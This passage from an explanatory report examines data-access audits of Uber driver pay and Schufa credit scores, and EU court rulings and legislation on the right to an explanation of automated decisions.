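Collecting the data was slow and expensive. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get replies from platforms. Proposed EU limits on access requests could make this harder. Worker Info Exchange also had to protect detailed records of where people had worked, some covering nearly a decade. The researchers advise others to work with a specialist organisation, and they want laws that require platforms to publish more data. The Trades Union Congress wants trade unions to have a collective right to workers' data, which would reduce the need to persuade drivers one at a time.

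### Uber's response

Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said it did not recognise the figures, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. The company said drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. It also said its average weekly share had been stable for several years.

The paper had already confirmed that Uber's mean share of the fare was stable. Its objection was that the mean concealed how that share varied with the fare. Some coverage omitted this distinction, including the BBC's, which reported that Uber's commission had risen from about 25% to 29% without explaining that 29% was a median and that the mean had not changed.

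Uber and the researchers also calculate the share differently. Suppose a trip's full price is £20, the passenger pays £16 after a £4 discount, and the driver receives £14. The researchers' method counts £6, or 30% of the full price, as Uber's share. Uber subtracts the discount, which leaves £2. The researchers argue that the full price is what Uber really thinks the trip is worth. Their method shows how a driver's pay compares with that price but overstates what Uber collected on discounted trips.

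Uber also subtracts fees paid to third parties, such as London's congestion charge. The researchers regarded these payments as refunds of drivers' expenses and left them out, partly because they could not match them to trips.

Uber told TaxiPoint that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. This is consistent with the audit, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. Worker Info Exchange's headline estimate that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year also has a weakness, because it was based on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30% rather than on the audit's UK data.

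The BBC reports that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while the paper describes a partnership with the group and credits an Oxford research programme with supporting the work. The group campaigns against Uber's pay system, and its international foundation has brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam. Uber rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). Independent confirmation would therefore be valuable, but it is getting harder to obtain. Uber stopped publishing its global share of fares in early 2025, according to the US workers' rights campaign group NELP (2025).

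### What donated credit files revealed in Germany

An earlier project, OpenSCHUFA, relied on data donation, in which people obtain their own data and give researchers a copy. Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency, keeps its formula secret, though its scores affect whether people can borrow money, rent a flat or get a phone contract. In 2018 two non-profit groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, asked people to request their free Schufa reports, photograph them and upload the images. Volunteers could also answer questions about themselves, including their age, income and missed payments, according to AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*.

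About 30,000 people requested their reports, but only about 3,000 uploaded them. The reports took weeks to arrive by post, and the organisers could not send reminders because they had not collected email addresses, in order to protect people's privacy, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019). Worker Info Exchange avoided this loss because Uber sent its replies directly to the group.

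Data journalists at Der Spiegel and the Bavarian public broadcaster analysed more than 2,000 of the reports. Köppen (2020) recounts in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* that younger men had worse scores than older men. People who had moved less often tended to score better. Schufa held at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the people.

Some people had poor scores although their files contained no unpaid debts. The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018) took this as a sign that the algorithm was prone to error, but a score is a forecast, and people who have never missed a payment can still differ in how likely they are to miss one. Showing that the scores were wrong would require records of who later repaid their debts.

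The most convincing discovery was that Schufa used several versions of its score at once, and the same person could do well on one and worse on another. In one case, two versions differed by up to 10%, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. A customer's chances could therefore depend on which version the bank had bought. This finding does not require a representative sample, because it compares each person's scores with one another. But the sample cannot show how many people in Germany had large differences between their scores.

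The project did not work out Schufa's formula. The organisers had planned to recruit more people from groups that were scarce in the data, but had to give up when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Schufa then began sending people less information, and its reports no longer included the scores from different versions. Schufa also forbade the journalists to quote or summarise its answers to their questions.

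In March 2026 Schufa introduced a new score based on twelve published criteria (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). People can now see what counts towards their score, but complaints have continued. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) reports that between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres heard from people whose scores had dropped, sometimes sharply, although they had not noticeably changed their behaviour.

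A newer project in Austria may be able to test whether credit scores are accurate. In 2025 the privacy group noyb collected more than 28,000 scores from 2,440 people who had requested their data from CRIF, a credit agency. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports that women averaged 547 points and men 522, and that scores rose by about 2.6 points with each year of age. The group planned to work with a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with participants' finances.

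## Court rulings on the right to know how an automated decision was made

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it does not specify what an organisation has to disclose. The files that Uber sent its drivers did not explain how its algorithm chose whom to offer a trip, and Schufa would not tell people how it calculated their credit scores. Since 2023, courts have settled much of what organisations must disclose, mostly in favour of drivers and consumers. People can now often find out why an algorithm gave them an unfavourable result, but the explanation will seldom show how the algorithm treats a group.

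### When an organisation owes an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human step in.

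It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The right of access in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR therefore includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers.

The link between the two articles gives operators a way to avoid explaining their decisions. If an employee approves the algorithm's result, the operator can argue that the decision was not solely automated. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Dutch rulings, European data protection regulators accept this argument only if the approval is more than a formality and the employee has the authority and competence to change the result.

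### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange and a British drivers' union supported the drivers. A lower court had ruled on the disputes in March 2021. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) described that earlier decision as the first time a court had recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR. However, the lower court had accepted Uber's account of how its staff reviewed suspected fraud.

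In two of the appeals, drivers wanted to know how the companies' systems affected their daily work. They asked Uber how it matched drivers with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings. They asked Ola about its "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and the way it allocated rides. Both companies argued that the answers would reveal trade secrets.

The court granted most of the requests. According to Metikoš, it required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For example, Uber might have to tell drivers that distance counts for more than ratings, without publishing its formula. The court held that refusing all information was neither necessary nor proportionate, because a partial explanation would still protect the companies' secrets.

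However, the court applied the right only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš considers this too narrow because the words "at least in those cases" can also cover other decisions that involve an algorithm. Austria's regulator had taken the broader view in 2020. The difference matters for systems like the hospital's risk score or Amsterdam's Smart Check, where the algorithm may largely determine the result but a person makes the final decision.

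The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which covers decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, even when a person makes the decision. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) argues that this right also leaves many legal questions unanswered, and that the GDPR cases can help answer them.

### Deactivated drivers and their human reviewers

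The third appeal came from four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Uber said that two members of its risk team then examined each case and had to consider other facts before confirming fraud. Uber's messages to three of the drivers gave no details of their alleged wrongdoing.

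The court found that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the decisions about those three drivers. Nobody had contacted them to hear their side. The court therefore treated the closures as solely automated and ruled that Uber had broken both Article 22 and Article 15. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible. That driver therefore lost and had no right to an explanation of the software's part in the decision.

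Uber could have supported its account with records of what the reviewers did. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures on drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a warning and before deciding whether to close their accounts. If the software flags 1,000 drivers and reviewers clear 200, the review clearly changes outcomes. If they clear only two, either the software is nearly always right or the reviewers approve whatever it suggests. An auditor could tell which by having someone else re-examine a random sample of the cases without seeing the software's result.

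The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Uber again cited trade secrets and said human teams had reviewed the decisions, Personnel Today reported.

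### Credit scores as decisions

The Amsterdam cases involved companies that both ran the algorithm and acted on its output. In lending, a credit agency usually calculates the score and a bank decides whether to offer a loan, so each can say the other is responsible for explaining a refusal.

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ. She asked Schufa to give her its data on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator rejected her complaint, and she took the regulator to court in Wiesbaden.

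The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the answer was yes, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court applied the three conditions in Article 22:

- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
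- The decision must be solely automated. Schufa's calculation was.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, Schufa would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how Schufa had calculated it. According to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the score counted as an automated decision even though a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan.

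Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, as a result, a credit agency has to comply with Article 22 itself. The CJEU treats the article as a ban in principle, so people do not have to object before it applies. Scores that largely determine a lender's decision are therefore unlawful unless an exception covers them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts, because the relevant law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

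The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose software screens job applicants, if employers almost never consider people the software has not recommended. But the vendor could argue that employers treat the software's score as only one factor among many, and an applicant would need the employers' records to show otherwise.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian case settled more of the details. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

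An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had to explain its decision or justify refusing. The agency gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged the city's decision, a Viennese court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said this included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

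In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated system works and of the result it produced for them. The credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in terms the person can understand, even if the system is complicated.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not meet the requirement, because most people could not understand them. It suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary, adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them.

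An explanation of this kind is easy to understand but hard to check. CK had good reason to doubt the agency's account because the score it disclosed contradicted the refusal. The CJEU held that if the Viennese court confirmed this contradiction, the agency would have to explain it. In most cases, however, a false explanation would not contradict anything the person already knew.

Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the operator no longer makes the final decision. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, because the law requires a decision in each case.

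The procedure allows a regulator to check the explanation against the real formula, even if the person never sees the formula. It is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court's order, and the Viennese court still had to decide exactly what CK should receive.

### A refused loan

An invented example shows what someone can now demand. Nadia applies for a loan and the bank refuses her because her credit score is 540. The bank rejects almost everyone who scores below 560. The credit agency calculates her score as follows:

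| Information used | Nadia's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 500 |
| Time at current address (10 points per year) | 1 year | 10 |
| Age of oldest bank account (5 points per year) | 4 years | 20 |
| Unpaid bills (60 points for none, 10 for one) | 1 phone bill | 10 |
| Total | | 540 |

Because the bank relies heavily on the score, the agency has to explain it. Nadia can demand a copy of her data and a plain account of how the agency used it. The agency could tell her that she would have scored 590 without the unpaid bill, or 560 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Either change would have been enough for the loan. The agency may not have to show her the table. If it claims the points are a trade secret, it must disclose them to the regulator or a court, which decides what she can see.

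The explanation could help Nadia. She might recognise the phone bill as one a previous tenant left unpaid, have the record corrected and apply again. With only the score, she would have known that she was refused for poor credit, but not that her record contained a mistake. If the bill was hers, she could still argue that one late payment or a recent move is weak evidence of whether she will repay a loan.

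### Patterns that individual explanations miss

Now suppose the bank receives applications from 1,000 people who recently moved to the country and 1,000 who have lived there all their lives. It approves 600 of the newcomers and 850 of the lifelong residents, an impact ratio of 0.71. Many newcomers have new addresses and new bank accounts, so their scores are low. The agency could give each of the 400 rejected newcomers an accurate explanation without any of them learning that the bank approved newcomers less often.

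An auditor could not calculate the approval rates from those 400 explanations alone, because they leave out the successful applicants. To find out whether the score underestimated newcomers, the auditor would also need to know who could have repaid. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, which is the problem of selective labels again.

A single explanation can expose a discriminatory rule if the system uses a protected attribute directly. If the agency told Nadia that she would have scored 30 points more as a man, she would have evidence of how it treated every woman it scored. The scorecards that the Dutch regulator obtained exposed such a rule by listing nationality as a risk indicator. A system that relies on proxies, such as time at an address, can produce a similar gap without any such rule appearing in an explanation.

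The Viennese expert wanted the list of other people's scores in order to check whether CK's explanation was accurate. This list would have come closest to providing data on a group. A regulator with such a list could also look for differences between groups, if it knew which group each person belonged to. The CJEU requires an operator to hand over other people's data only when the explanation would contain them, so the ruling does not create a general right to an audit.

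People can combine their own files, as the Uber drivers did in the audit of their pay. They can also authorise a non-profit group to complain or sue on their behalf under Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets each country decide whether such groups may act without being asked. FES's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* recommends that full use of Article 80 be mandatory, so that workers' representatives could enforce these rights more easily.

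### Proposed limits on access requests

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make some of these cases harder to win. At present, an organisation can refuse an access request, or charge for it, only if it proves that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The proposal would also let organisations refuse or charge for requests from people who "abuse" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would lower the standard of proof as well, and an organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request was excessive.

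The CJEU, by contrast, allows an organisation to refuse a contrived request for data but does not treat wanting evidence for a genuine dispute as abuse. In October 2023, it ruled that a patient could obtain a free copy of dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist, without giving a reason. In 2026, in *Brillen Rottler*, it accepted that even a first request can be abusive if the organisation proves that the person made it to create grounds for compensation. The case concerned a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter and demanded his data 13 days later.

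The Commission presents the package as a way to simplify the law and make Europe more competitive. It estimates that the whole package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission describes current rules as a perceived obstacle to competing in AI and insists that fundamental rights will remain protected, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

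The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to Europe's trade unions, tried to fill part of that gap. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had led to successful claims or action by regulators, including the cases against Uber and Ola. They concluded that under these rules the drivers could have found it harder to get their data, because the companies could have objected that the drivers wanted it as evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to write narrower requests, challenge refusals or hire lawyers to get information their employer already holds.

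The study also considered a proposed change to Article 22. When an organisation claims that it needs an automated decision for a contract, a court can currently consider whether a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Turki reports that, under the proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. Uber could therefore argue more easily that it needed automated fraud detection to manage its contracts with drivers.

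These conclusions are predictions about how courts would apply a text that may still change, and they come from an institute with an interest in workers' rights. Courts could interpret "abuse" narrowly and reach the same results as before. But the concern about access requests is realistic, because Uber argued in 2021 that drivers were abusing the right of access by using it to gather evidence about their employment status. The lower court rejected that argument, but the new wording would give it more support. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”*, the Commission had itself published a study in April 2025 that called the Uber and Ola cases "prime examples of successful strategic litigation".

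The final text is still uncertain. Member states removed several of the proposed changes to the GDPR in a March 2026 compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which still urged lawmakers to reject the whole proposal. The Council's position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and makes it easier to train AI on such data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council, so the existing rules on access requests still apply for now.

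### New rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives stronger rights to people who work through platforms such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Its rules on algorithms cover self-employed workers as well as employees. They also apply to systems that only support a human decision, so a platform cannot avoid explaining a decision by showing that a person approved it.

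Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decisions their systems make or support, what data and main parameters the systems use, and how important each parameter is. A worker can demand an explanation of an individual decision. If the platform restricts or closes an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Only a human may decide to close an account. A driver working in the EU whose account was closed the way the three successful Amsterdam drivers' accounts were would be entitled to a human decision and written reasons from the start.

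The directive also addresses patterns that individual explanations do not reveal. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part and receive the results. They can bring in an expert of their choice, whom the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned. The expert could ask how often the platform closes the accounts of different groups of workers, or whether drivers are spending more time waiting for work.

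The platform still conducts the evaluation and holds the data, so the results will depend on how much it shares and how firmly national authorities enforce the rules. The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where many of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked. It also does not cover borrowers, benefit claimants or applicants for ordinary jobs. They can demand explanations of some decisions about themselves but have no comparable right to an evaluation of the whole system.
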